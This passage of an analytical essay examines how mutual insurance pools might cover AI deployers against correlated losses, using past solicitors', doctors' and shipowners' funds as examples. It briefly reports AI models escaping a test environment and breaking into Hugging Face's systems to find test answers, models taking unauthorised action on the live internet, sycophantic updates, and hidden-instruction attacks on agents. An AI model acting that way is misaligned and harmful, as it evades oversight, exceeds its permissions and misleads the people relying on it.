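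The Irish economy had collapsed, and a large share of the new claims against solicitors concerned property transactions. If claims had arrived independently, the yearly number would rarely have been more than about 30 above or below 200.

The fund lost nearly all its reserves in the same crisis. Dorgan says it had taken advice and invested in securities that were supposed to be easy to sell, such as those of Irish banks. But a third of the portfolio was in a single bond that the fund thought Dresdner Bank had issued. Morgan Stanley had created the bond by repackaging another one, and it lost 97 percent of its value, according to court papers described in The Irish Times' *Solicitors' fund sues brokers over bond advice*. Bloxham, the stockbroker that had recommended the bond, settled the fund's lawsuit but collapsed in 2012. The fund was still pursuing the money eight years later, according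 to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors’ insurer can seek judgment for €4.9m* (2020).

Stuart Gilhooly, a member who argued for rescuing the fund, blamed the claims and called the bond's collapse "not pivotal". That is fair if we consider only the bond, which cost the fund about €8 million. But the fund's 2007 reserves would have covered its share of the claims. In 2011 the Law Society put total claims at €202 million, of which reinsurers covered about 90 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Solicitors question if Law Society should help bail out legal insurer*, leaving the fund about €20 million to pay. On these estimates, the fund became insolvent because its claims rose while its investments fell. A pool of AI deployers should therefore avoid keeping its reserves in AI companies' shares, which would probably fall after the kind of failure that produced its claims.

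The fund had no power to make members pay more. Gilhooly thought few would volunteer, since most had no claims outstanding and so had nothing to lose. The Law Society instead proposed that every practising solicitor, insured with the fund or not, pay about €200 a year for ten years, up to a total of €16 million. By then the fund insured only 22 percent of firms. Opponents objected to rescuing a private, unregulated company that had discretion over whether to pay a claim. They also cited a Deloitte estimate of €308 million for the fund's liabilities, as The Irish Times' *Ballot on rescuing solicitors' insurer to begin this week* reported.

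The rescue, which solicitors backed in a postal ballot, went better than its opponents had feared. A new board settled claims and halved running costs, the levy ended three years early, and the final cost was €11.1 million.

Reinsurers paid far more. In the worst years they paid out four to five times what they had received in premiums, and Dorgan puts the insurance market's total loss on the fund at nearly €100 million. The reinsurers could absorb the loss because Irish solicitors were presumably a small part of their business. But the rescue still depended on their paying. The Law Society feared that if they refused, solicitors could face claims of up to €300 million.

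### Funds that charged too little

A pool can also fail without any common shock if its members pay too little. If each of the 200 hospitals pays $80,000 a year instead of the $100,000 needed to cover its risk, the pool loses $4 million in an average year. Spreading the members across different AI models would not help, because they would still be paying too little. England's Solicitors Indemnity Fund seems to have suffered from a common shock and low contributions at the same time.

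United Medical Protection, once the largest doctors' fund in Australia, charged premiums that covered the claims patients reported each year, but not the later claims that would arise from that year's treatment, according to the limbic's *Why medical indemnity is back on the agenda*. If claims arrive five years after treatment on average, such a fund owes about five years of claims for which it has never charged. It can continue only while new contributions keep coming in, even if every claim is independent of the others.

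United Medical Protection, an Australian doctors' fund, faced shocks that affected its members in common. In November 2000 it demanded an extra full year's premium from them, according to NSW Parliament's *Medical Negligence and Professional Indemnity Insurance*. In 2001 the insurer HIH, which reinsured many of the doctors' funds, collapsed. In *Medical Indemnity Webcast Rural Health Education Foundation*, the Australian Medical Association also blamed the September 11 attacks and a rise in the number and size of claims, including one case worth $14 million. The fund went into provisional liquidation in 2002.

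The Australian government guaranteed the fund's payments and took over liabilities that doctors' funds had not set money aside for. Prime Minister Howard (2002) announced in *Medical Indemnity Insurance* that the government planned to recover the money over at least five years through a levy on the doctors in those funds. Lawyers Weekly's *The resuscitation of UMP* reports that the arrangement removed A$460 million in liabilities from the fund's balance sheet and that the liquidator never drew on the guarantees. The fund recovered and is now part of Avant, which insures over half of Australia's doctors, according to Avant's *Members’ Annual Report 2025* (2025).

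PIE Mutual, Ohio's largest malpractice insurer, seems to have failed more because of its own conduct than because of a wider crisis. State regulators closed it in 1998, a few years before the next nationwide malpractice crisis. It owed about $275 million more than it had, according to Insurance Journal (2000). PIE's law firm and auditor later paid $18.75 million to settle allegations about their work for it, without admitting guilt.

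Broader evidence suggests that some American malpractice insurers charged too little in those years. Harrington, Danzon and Epstein (2008), in *“Crises” in medical malpractice insurance*, couldn't observe prices directly, so they checked whether insurers whose premium income grew quickly between 1994 and 1999 later had to raise their estimates of what claims would cost. Among growing insurers, faster growth tended to be followed by higher estimates, as we would expect if these companies had won customers by charging too little.

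Underpricing was probably more common among insurers that didn't specialise in malpractice, which is mildly reassuring for pools. Earlier research by Danzon and others also found that doctor-run insurers were much less likely than commercial ones to leave a state's market.

A pool can look for underpricing by comparing each year's premiums with what that year's claims eventually cost. A shortfall in nearly every year suggests that premiums are too low, while a sudden shortfall involving claims from many members suggests a common cause.

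### What AI deployers have in common

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford for a provider to make "a mistake that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", as quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few model providers was the clearest problem that is new to insurers.

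The 80 percent figure could overstate or understate a pool's risk of many losses at once. Each provider offers several models with different weaknesses, so a fault in one wouldn't necessarily affect all of the provider's customers. But a pool of hospitals may be much more concentrated than the market. If 150 of its 200 members buy the same program for writing discharge letters, a bug in that program could harm patients at all 150, whichever model it runs on.

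Losses can also have common causes outside the model. Three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on, so a failure at one could affect many members. A court ruling that widens deployers' liability would affect every member, and it could raise the cost of old claims as well as new ones. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

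Many developers of AI applications keep a backup model from a second provider. Whether that helps depends on the cause.

| Common cause | Example | Would a backup model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | A model or its cloud service stops working | Yes, if the backup runs on a different cloud |
| Bad update | A new version makes more errors | Only after someone notices |
| Faulty application | A program copies yesterday's prescriptions | No, because the fault is outside the model |
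| Universal attack | Hidden text takes control of many kinds of agent | Only if the backup resists the attack |
| Withdrawn model | A provider retires a widely used model | Yes, but members may have tested the backup less |
| Court ruling | An appeal court widens deployers' liability | No |

Backups work best against outages, which are obvious and usually cause inconvenience, and worst against unnoticed errors, which are more likely to injure someone. If a model starts to print plausible but wrong doses, the hospital won't know to switch. A backup would be more useful as a check. The hospital could give a sample of cases to both models and have a pharmacist review any letters that disagree about the dose.

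Switching providers can also create a new concentration of risk. If every member has the same backup, an outage at their main provider moves them all to the backup at once, which may overload it. A pool should therefore ask members about their backups as well as their main models.

### What has happened so far

In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic, and it sometimes reinforced users' delusions. In a week, 200 hospitals that each use the same model to produce 50,000 letters a year would send about 192,000 letters. If an update added one dangerous error per 10,000 letters, and the provider reversed it after a week, about 19 patients would receive a letter with such an error.

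Researchers have also found weaknesses that many companies shared. One could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Leung and colleagues describe another in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions take effect without a click from the user. Researchers have shown that such instructions can spread from one agent to another. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no attack on a shared weakness that had caused a major loss. They credit rapid repairs, and note that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives hidden faults less time to accumulate.

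That month, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with the safety guardrails switched off. The models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw to look for the answers to the test. They touched no customer data.

This was a single incident at one company, so it isn't an example of correlated losses. Later tests are more relevant. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. If models from different providers misbehave in similar ways, a pool whose members use several providers will be less protected than it seems.

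AI may also let criminals attack more members at once. In July the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware attack in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest. Gangs once needed a team for each attack, which limited how many they could carry out. CSIS cites an estimate that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw within about 10 hours, compared with more than two years in 2018. If a pool's members take a week to install patches, many of them could be attacked together.

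We can't determine r for AI deployers from any of these incidents. A pool can still ask each member which application, model version, cloud service and backup it uses, then work out how many members any one failure would affect. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks this for the whole market. They also want insurers to model disasters in enough detail to estimate the worst loss in 100 or 250 years. A new pool would mostly be guessing at those estimates, but even a rough count would be enough for it to see that 150 members depended on one program.

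### Paying less

The pool of 200 hospitals in the earlier example has $60 million in reserves. If a fault leads to 50 claims of $10 million each, the pool owes $500 million, so it must either pay less or find another $440 million.

Excluding losses caused by a provider's failure would protect the fund completely. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, because insurers can't yet price these losses. But each hospital would then face a $10 million claim alone, and under its contract it might recover no more than a year's fees from the supplier. A rich hospital's patients would still be paid, but a small clinic's patients might get very little.

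The exclusion would also be hard to apply. If a model misread an ambiguous prescription and a doctor then approved the letter without reading it, the hospital and the pool could argue for years over whose failure caused the injury. A narrower exclusion would do less harm. The pool could refuse to pay for members' own lost income when a model stops working but still cover injuries to other people.

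A cap per event limits the pool's losses without removing cover entirely. If the pool pays at most $100 million for losses with a common cause, each patient with a $10 million claim gets $2 million from it and has to collect the rest from the hospital. The pool should hold back some money at first, because early claimants could otherwise use up the whole $100 million before later ones discover their injuries.

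The contract also has to define what counts as one event. Suppose a faulty model produces wrong doses for three months, and its provider releases a new version halfway through without fixing the fault. If each version counts as a separate event, the pool may owe $200 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider specifying in advance what links losses into one event. A pool could, for example, treat all losses from the same fault as one event, however many versions contained it.

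### Collecting more from members

A supplementary call for the whole $440 million would cost each hospital $2.2 million, or 22 times its usual yearly contribution. Some couldn't pay, especially among the 50 already dealing with claims. If 40 hospitals defaulted, the other 160 would owe $2.75 million each, and some of those might default too.

Members would need to know the most they could owe. If the rules limited calls to three years' contributions, the pool could raise $60 million, which would double its reserves but still leave most of the $500 million unpaid. The same call would be plenty in a year with ten claims. The rules would also have to keep members liable after they leave, or hospitals would resign as soon as they heard about a serious fault.

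Limiting how many members may rely on one model could reduce the variation in average losses more than adding members does. Suppose the pool spreads its 200 hospitals evenly over four models that fail independently, so that losses are correlated, at 0.05, only among hospitals using the same model. The standard deviation of the average loss then falls from $233,000 to about $131,000 per member, a drop of about $102,000, compared with $9,000 from adding 1,800 hospitals.

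The pool could also afford the worst event. A fault affecting a quarter of a model's users would now produce about 12 or 13 claims instead of 50, costing around $125 million. After spending its reserves, the pool would need about $325,000 from each hospital, a little over three years' contributions. With a slightly higher limit on calls, it could pay every injured patient in full.

Limiting how many members can use the same model doesn't reduce average losses. With members spread across four models, any of which could fail, the pool would have a smaller crisis about every 30 years instead of a huge one every 120. The limits also won't help if the four models share a weakness or the hospitals run them all through the same program. And if one model makes half as many mistakes as the others, forcing members away from it would mean more injured patients. The pool could instead let hospitals use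 the safer model and charge them extra for the concentration.

### Can reinsurers absorb it?

Reinsurance could pay the hospitals' $440 million in full, as it paid most of the Irish claims. If the bad year comes about once in 120 years, reinsurers would pay out about $3.7 million a year on average. They would charge more than that, because they would have to hold capital against the loss and couldn't be sure of the odds. The pool could probably still afford the cover, but it might not find a seller, since specialist AI policies currently cover each customer for at most $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS.

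Traditional reinsurance can still work when a shared model fails, because reinsurers also cover unrelated risks such as earthquakes, shipping losses and factory fires. CSIS overstates the problem when it argues that reinsurance does not function in this case because a thousand policyholders then behave like one large one. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain.

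The main difficulty is that a reinsurer may not know how much of its business depends on one AI model. Besides the hospital pool, it may cover banks, software companies and law firms that use that model, often under policies that never mention AI. A reinsurer that can't add up these exposures has good reason to exclude them or offer very little cover. Pools that reported which models their members used would be easier to reinsure.

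A pool should avoid depending on one reinsurer. The collapse of HIH, a shared reinsurer, harmed several Australian doctors' funds at once, even though their members treated different patients.

### The shipowners' layers

Shipowners have covered very large claims through mutual clubs for much longer. They founded the first protection and indemnity club in 1855, after a change in British law exposed them to new liabilities. Twelve clubs now insure over 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage (Afroze, 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*).

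A club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and all twelve clubs share the cost above that. In 2025–26 they had joint reinsurance that covered a single claim up to $3.1 billion, and they had agreed to share claims beyond that up to a total of about $9 billion. Afroze proposes similar layers for AI. Separate pools for finance, hiring and healthcare would each pay claims up to $50 million, share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsure anything larger.

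These layers suit an oil spill, where a single ship can create an enormous liability. AI failures may instead produce many small claims. If a hospital pool owed $500 million on one claim, it would pay the first $50 million and share the other $450 million. If it owed $500,000 on each of 1,000 claims, no claim would reach the shared layer, and the pool would pay the whole $500 million itself.

The same problem arises with a member's own retention. Suppose a chatbot error leaves an airline owing 10,000 passengers C$812 each, the amount Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt. The airline would pay the full C$8.12 million if its C$500,000 retention applied to each claim, but only the first C$500,000 if it applied to the whole event, with the pool paying the other C$7.62 million. A pool for AI deployers should therefore apply its layers to the total loss from a common cause.

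Sharing claims protects pools less when one fault causes losses in all of them. It works for ships because a wreck off Spain doesn't cause one off Japan. But suppose one faulty model costs the finance, hiring and healthcare pools $500 million each. Each pool keeps $50 million of its loss and passes $450 million to the shared layer, which then owes $1.35 billion. Split equally, that is $450 million per pool, so each pool still pays the full $500 million.

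Shipowners' clubs also face correlated risks, such as war, and they don't always keep covering them. According to CSIS, war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz ended on 5 March 2026, during the US–Iran war. The clubs' long record is good evidence that competitors can share the losses from very large, separate accidents, but much weaker evidence that they could share the losses from a fault that hits every member in the same week.

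### Investors and the state

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put cash into a separate company, which holds it safely and pays them a high return. If a defined disaster happens, the cash goes towards the losses and the investors may lose everything they put in. Because the cash is set aside in advance, the payout doesn't depend on a reinsurer staying solvent.

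AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers and estimates that they would cost 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, they could fund $350 million to $500 million of cover. For the hospital pool, a $440 million bond would cost $44 million to $62 million a year, but its members contribute only $20 million a year. Even a $100 million bond would take at least half of their contributions.

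AI catastrophe bonds would also probably cost investors money just as AI companies' shares were falling, so investors may demand a higher return than they would on hurricane bonds.

Victims could still wait a long time for the money. A bond that pays only after courts have awarded damages may take years. One that pays after a measurable event, such as an outage of a certain length, is faster but could miss a fault that injures many people without causing such an event. A third design, in which the bond pays once AI losses across an industry pass a set total, would best suit thousands of small claims, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

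A government can cover losses that private insurers won't, and can compel people to contribute. The United States did this for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and the United Kingdom helped set up a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. In the American nuclear scheme, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion, with the government backing both.

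CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar layered scheme for AI, but doubts that anyone could simply copy the nuclear one. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator. Tens of thousands of organisations use AI models in their business processes, and the models' failures may look like unrelated mistakes at first. Officials would know within hours that a reactor had failed, but they might need months to establish that 3,000 wrong doses, rejected loans and false refund offers came from the same faulty update.

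A free guarantee would also weaken the incentive to prevent such failures. Trout and colleagues report evidence of moral hazard in the American terrorism scheme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus. A government that backed AI pools could charge them for the cover, and more if most of a pool's members relied on one model.

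Australia's experience suggests that a guarantee need not be ruinously expensive. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management Administration and Monitoring Indemnity Insurance Fund* put total spending on the medical indemnity schemes since they began at under A$450 million. However, the problem there was mostly unfunded old claims, and the government had time to spread the cost. The scheme for incidents before July 2002 still operates, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Incurred-But-Not-Reported (IBNR) Indemnity Scheme*.

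For AI, a state scheme would work better if it started paying once total losses from one fault passed a threshold, however small the individual claims were. Pools would then have to show which of their losses came from that fault. A hospital that hadn't recorded which model version wrote each letter might be unable to do this, and its patients could miss out on state money meant for them.

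## Who would join a pool of AI deployers, and in what legal form

Doctors and shipowners founded their pools when commercial insurers would not cover them. Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, but AI deployers are still under much less pressure than doctors were in the 1970s.

### Insurers exclude AI

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American business insurance, published six forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. Insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

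The broadest exclusion form applies to general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers businesses against claims for injuring people, damaging property or harming someone through their advertising. It removes cover for any such claim that arises out of generative AI, however small AI's part in the work. A builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could have no cover for a later claim on that project.

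By April, W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). Berkley also wrote a much wider exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and directors' decisions. It excludes claims over any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, as Afroze describes. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

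These figures are for permissions to use an exclusion, not policies that contain one. An insurer that files the same form in forty states presumably produces forty records. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said that nobody would know how widely insurers use the forms until policies come up for renewal (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). ISO's general liability forms also don't affect many of the claims deployers fear, because those claims fall under other policies. A wrong dose in a discharge letter would normally lead to a claim on the hospital's malpractice policy, and a biased hiring model to a claim on the employer's employment practices policy. For those deployers, exclusions like Berkley's matter more.

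Insurers have reason to worry. AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher that Carrier Management (2026) reported. The data came from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23 percent of the cases, and these seem to concern how developers build their systems more than how hospitals or lenders use them.

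### Is this another malpractice crisis?

Companies that lose cover can buy some of it back. Leung and colleagues list a policy from Armilla with a limit of $25 million and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with a limit of $50 million. The AIUC policy is tied to an audit against the company's own standard. The insurer HSB began selling a policy for small businesses in March 2026. Testudo, which is backed by Lloyd's of London, can quote a price within an hour, its chief executive told Ross (2026).

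Few companies seem to have bought such policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, says most have not, and many have lost AI cover anyway (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). An informal poll at a Bermuda insurance conference in June found nobody in a sizeable audience with AI liability cover, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurance industry yet to catch up with AI risk*. Neither source is a proper survey.

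Arizona's doctors in 1975 faced a fixed date when their main insurer would stop covering them entirely. A deployer whose policy gains an AI exclusion keeps the rest of its coverage, may not notice the change, and can go on using AI. Many policies still cover AI errors because they don't mention AI. The limits on specialist policies are high enough for most claims so far, such as the $2.5 million that Earnest paid over its lending models.

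Deployers are worse off in one respect than companies were when ISO first excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, because those companies could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes found that no "admitted" product, meaning one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state, fills the gap left by the AI exclusions.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly announced a mutual, a jointly owned insurer or a risk retention group (a type of member-owned liability insurer) to cover AI deployers. Leung and colleagues only predict that some sectors may experiment with them. The healthcare risk retention group PCH Mutual uses AI in its claims and underwriting work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Risk Retention Groups* (2026), but this makes it a deployer rather than a pool that covers deployers. Demand for a pool would probably grow quickly if AI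 exclusions spread through malpractice and employment policies.

### Why the safest deployers may stay out

A voluntary pool may attract mainly high-risk members. Suppose 200 hospitals have expected yearly AI losses spread evenly between $50,000 and $150,000. The pool can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $100,000. Each hospital would pay up to $20,000 more than its expected loss to be rid of the risk.

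Hospitals that expect to lose less than $80,000 won't join at that price. The others lose $115,000 on average, so the pool has to raise its charge to that amount. Hospitals that expect to lose less than $95,000 then leave. This process, which economists call adverse selection, continues until the charge reaches $130,000 and only the 80 riskiest hospitals remain.

The safest hospitals won't necessarily leave the pool, and would stay at the original price if each were willing to pay $50,000 more than its expected loss. A pool can also inspect applicants and turn away the careless, as ALAS does, or charge members less if they have safeguards it can check. But a new AI pool would have little claims history to guide these decisions, and two hospitals using the same program may have given it very different permissions.

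If membership is compulsory, all 200 hospitals return and the charge falls to $100,000. The safest hospital then pays twice its expected losses, and the safer half together pay about $2.5 million a year towards the riskier half's claims. English solicitors quarrelled over subsidies like this until they voted to end their compulsory fund. A compulsory pool also can't turn anyone away, and it can hardly expel a member without stopping that member from using AI.

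To keep its safest members, a pool would need a law requiring deployers to join it, as Oregon does for lawyers. If the law only required deployers to have insurance, the safest could leave the pool for a cheaper commercial policy. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout argues that compulsory insurance eliminates adverse selection and so keeps premiums down. That is plausible for the market as a whole, but adverse selection can still affect a single pool if its members can choose another insurer.

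### What professions have and deployers lack

Oregon can enforce its rule because lawyers need a licence, and the bar that runs the fund also regulates them. Lawyers also do broadly similar work, and courts have long experience of judging whether a lawyer took reasonable care. Organisations that use AI don't share these features just because they use AI, though some share them for other reasons.

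| Deployer | Licence it could lose | Similarity of work | Standard of care | Who could compel membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Yes, held by each lawyer | High | Well established, with new rules on AI citations | Courts or state bars |
| Hospitals | Yes | High | Well established for medicine, unsettled for AI | State legislatures and health regulators |
| Banks | Yes | High for lending, lower elsewhere | Detailed lending rules | Legislatures and bank regulators |
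| Employers that screen applicants | Usually not for hiring | Similar screening, very different businesses | Discrimination law, but little on how to test a model | Legislatures only |
| Companies with customer chatbots | Usually not | Low | General duty to take care | Legislatures only |

Among AI deployers, law firms come closest to fitting the mutual pool model, closely followed by hospitals. But both already have pools, such as ALAS for law firms and CRICO for hospitals, so they need a new one least.

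Using an existing malpractice pool to cover AI errors would also prevent disputes over which pool is responsible. If a program wrote the wrong dose in a letter and a doctor approved it without reading it, a hospital's separate AI and malpractice pools could each argue that the other should pay, while the patient waited. A single pool covering both errors would only have to decide how much the hospital owed. It could also use its old malpractice files to compare errors in AI-written letters with errors in letters that doctors wrote themselves.

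Banks are promising candidates because they have strong regulators and keep careful records of their decisions, but the largest can pay most AI claims themselves, and banks have good reason to hide their lending models from competitors. A pool of small banks that buy the same kind of lending software seems more likely than one of large banks. Its members would gain more from shared testing, although they would also be more likely to share a fault.

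Employers are the hardest deployers to bring into a pool. A supermarket and a law firm may both use the same program to reject applicants, but if either tests the program badly, no regulator can stop it from hiring. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to sue, so employers have little reason to join a pool voluntarily. If legislators want these applicants to have a fund to claim from, they will probably have to create it.

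### Afroze's compulsory pools

Afroze's 2026 proposal for AI Mutual Risk Pools would start with separate pools for financial services, healthcare and human resources. Each pool would include organisations that use AI and vendors that supply it. Organisations above a certain size would have to join. Afroze's examples are an employer that uses AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, and a vendor whose systems process more than 100,000 credit applications.

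Members would elect a board of vendors and deployers, and the board would hire professional managers. Each member's contribution would depend on the scale of its AI use and on its safety practices, under a formula that all members could see. Basic requirements might include written test procedures, human review of high-impact decisions and incident reports. Members that did more, such as commissioning outside audits, would pay less. If a member had serious failings, the pool could suspend its cover until the member fixed them.

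An injured person would claim from the pool instead of suing the vendor or the deployer, and wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The pool might pay set amounts for some injuries, such as discrimination by a hiring model, and more to people who could show special losses. It would then recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the failure. The largest claims would go through the layers modelled on the shipowners' clubs.

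Afroze would begin with voluntary pools, perhaps in finance, and use legislation to make membership compulsory over several years. The legislation would also protect the pools from antitrust claims and put them under insurance regulators. Commercial insurers could still sell extra cover or provide reinsurance.

No-fault payment is the proposal's most attractive part. A patient given the wrong dose could be paid without spending years finding out whether the model, the program or the doctor caused the mistake. It works less well for hiring. Rejecting an applicant is usually lawful, so the pool would still have to decide whether the model had discriminated, which is most of what a court would decide. The pool could do this much more cheaply than a court if it tested the model once and applied the result to every applicant. It would also need to tell those applicants that they had a claim.

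Compensating more people would cost more, and Afroze doesn't estimate what members would pay. If a biased model wrongly rejected 2,000 applicants and the pool paid each $5,000, one employer's mistake would cost $10 million. That may be fair compensation for the harm, but members now pay only when somebody sues and wins or settles. Legislators would also have to decide whether people who took the set amount could still sue for more.

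Recovering the money from negligent members could defeat the purpose of joining, because negligence is the main liability that deployers want to insure. If the pool paid a patient $5 million and then billed the hospital for the full amount because its doctor hadn't read the letter, the hospital would have paid contributions for years and received almost no protection. A better rule would cap what the pool can recover for ordinary carelessness, perhaps at $500,000, and allow full recovery only when a member had knowingly broken the rules or hidden a fault.

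The thresholds also need more work. If 200 people apply for each job and every automatic rejection counts as a decision, an employer passes 10,000 decisions after about 50 vacancies. If only hires count, very few employers will ever reach that number. More important, a size threshold exempts the small companies that are least able to pay the people they harm. In Texas, compulsory insurance mainly changed the behaviour of small oil and gas producers, so an AI rule that exempts small companies may miss the ones whose behaviour it could change most.

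Compulsory membership also weakens the threat of suspension. If the pool suspended a hospital's cover, either the hospital's patients would have no fund or the hospital would have to switch off its AI systems. Switching them off is sometimes right, but a health regulator should make that decision, not a board that includes the hospital's competitors and suppliers.

The voluntary start may be the weakest step, because adverse selection would be at its worst while the pools were still unproven. Afroze cites a 2004 article by Peter Siegelman to support compulsion, although its subtitle calls adverse selection "An Exaggerated Threat". If the threat is exaggerated, the pools could manage without compulsion for longer, but otherwise the early pools could fill with careless members and fail before the law forced anyone else to join. Starting with members that have passed an inspection would reduce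 that danger.

### A mutual for the developers instead

Trout and colleagues propose a mutual for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would cover disasters that ordinary insurers can't, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. Four of them, including Trout, list their affiliation as AIUC, which sells AI insurance. AIUC might benefit from the mutual, because taking on the worst risks could make its ordinary policies safer to sell. Trout had already suggested in the 2024 paper, as an independent researcher, that developers might insure themselves through a mutual.

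The model for an AI mutual is NEIL, the American nuclear operators' mutual. Trout and colleagues expect an AI mutual to spread good practice, pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, and put peer pressure on careless members.

Trout (2025) explains why developers would need outside pressure to form a mutual. Commercial insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, but they would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A mutual could provide the $2 billion of cover that Trout would require, and return any surplus to its members. The government would press developers to form one by threatening to make insurers cover them jointly through a special association, at a higher price.

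Trout would not let developers meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures. Companies the size of Google and Microsoft could easily fund one, but it would share their optimism about their models and have little reason to demand precautions they didn't want. Captives would also leave smaller developers with nobody to share their risks.

In a mutual of five developers, each would have a strong reason to watch the others. If one caused a $2 billion loss and the mutual had no reinsurance, each would pay $400 million. But five members are too few to spread risk well, and if the law required this insurance, they could keep a competitor out of the market by refusing to admit it. The government could prevent that by requiring the mutual to accept any developer that met published safety standards.

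NEIL is good evidence that competitors can inspect one another closely, but weaker evidence that they will do so to protect outsiders. It mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of outages, while a separate body, American Nuclear Insurers, covers most of their liability to other people. A nuclear operator has a strong incentive to protect a reactor worth billions, whereas an AI developer may lose much less of its own property if someone uses its model to help attack a power grid.

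A developers' mutual might remove some of the worst risks from a deployers' pool, but it would not replace the pool, because it would not pay for one wrong dose or one biased hiring decision. In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes that developers alone should be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", even without fault, up to a high cap. If a faulty model injured patients at fifty hospitals and the event met the definition, the patients would claim from the developer rather than the hospitals' pool. The law would still need to let the developer recover money from a hospital that had ignored a warning. Otherwise, that hospital would have less reason to act on the next one.

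### Choosing a legal form

Deployers that want their own pool could use one of several existing legal forms. These differ in who may join, what the pool may cover and what happens if it runs out of money.

| Form | How it works | What it permits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| US risk retention group | Members with similar liabilities own a liability insurer | Cover in every state under one state's licence | No state guarantee fund pays claims if it fails |
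| Pure captive | One company owns its insurer | Tailored cover and direct access to reinsurance | No sharing with other companies |
| Group captive | Several companies own an insurer together | The same, with shared losses | Often needs a licensed insurer to issue its policies |
| Reciprocal exchange | Members insure one another by contract, through a manager | Sharing without shareholders | Members depend heavily on the manager |
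| UK discretionary mutual | Members ask a board to pay their claims | Payment for losses that no wording foresaw | The board may refuse |

The risk retention group looks like the best fit for American deployers in the same field. Congress created the form in 1981 and broadened it in 1986, and members own their group, according to Artemis' *Risk Retention Groups (RRG)*. Professionals already use it. The Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation's *Registered Federal Risk Retention Groups* (2026) includes MCIC Vermont, which is also a reciprocal exchange, and the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking lists some lawyers' groups organised as mutuals and others as reciprocals.

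Such groups can offer small members services that they could not buy alone. One group for nonprofit organisations employs two lawyers to answer members' questions about employment law and provides free driver training, according to United Policyholders' *RRGs Thriving 25 Years After Law's Passage*. The article's praise for these groups comes from people who run them, but small AI deployers lack services of this kind.

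A risk retention group may insure only liability. It could pay a patient injured by a faulty letter, but not a hospital whose AI agent deleted the hospital's own database. Its members must also face similar or related liabilities. Fifty hospitals clearly meet this requirement, but a regulator might not accept that fifty unrelated companies do just because they all use chatbots. No state fund would pay the group's claims if it became insolvent, so its reserves and reinsurance matter even more to the people its members harm.

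Captives need the least cooperation, so they will probably come first. InsuranceNewsNet's *Why captives should prepare for AI liability risks* suggests that companies use them to write separate AI policies or to set money aside. A large bank could do this within months. Its captive might help it pay claims, but the bank would learn only from its own mistakes. A group captive would be much closer to a professional pool.

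A discretionary mutual suits a new technology in one way, because its board can pay for accidents that nobody thought to include in a contract. But members can ask for payment but have no right to it, so neither an injured patient nor a regulator that wants proof of cover can count on the money. The Irish solicitors' fund had similar discretion. A law requiring AI insurance should probably not accept a discretionary mutual unless the mutual gives up its right to refuse valid claims.

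### Compulsory insurance or independent inspectors?

Legislators could instead require deployers to buy commercial insurance, or have private inspectors certify them. The debate so far is mostly about developers, but much of it applies to deployers too.

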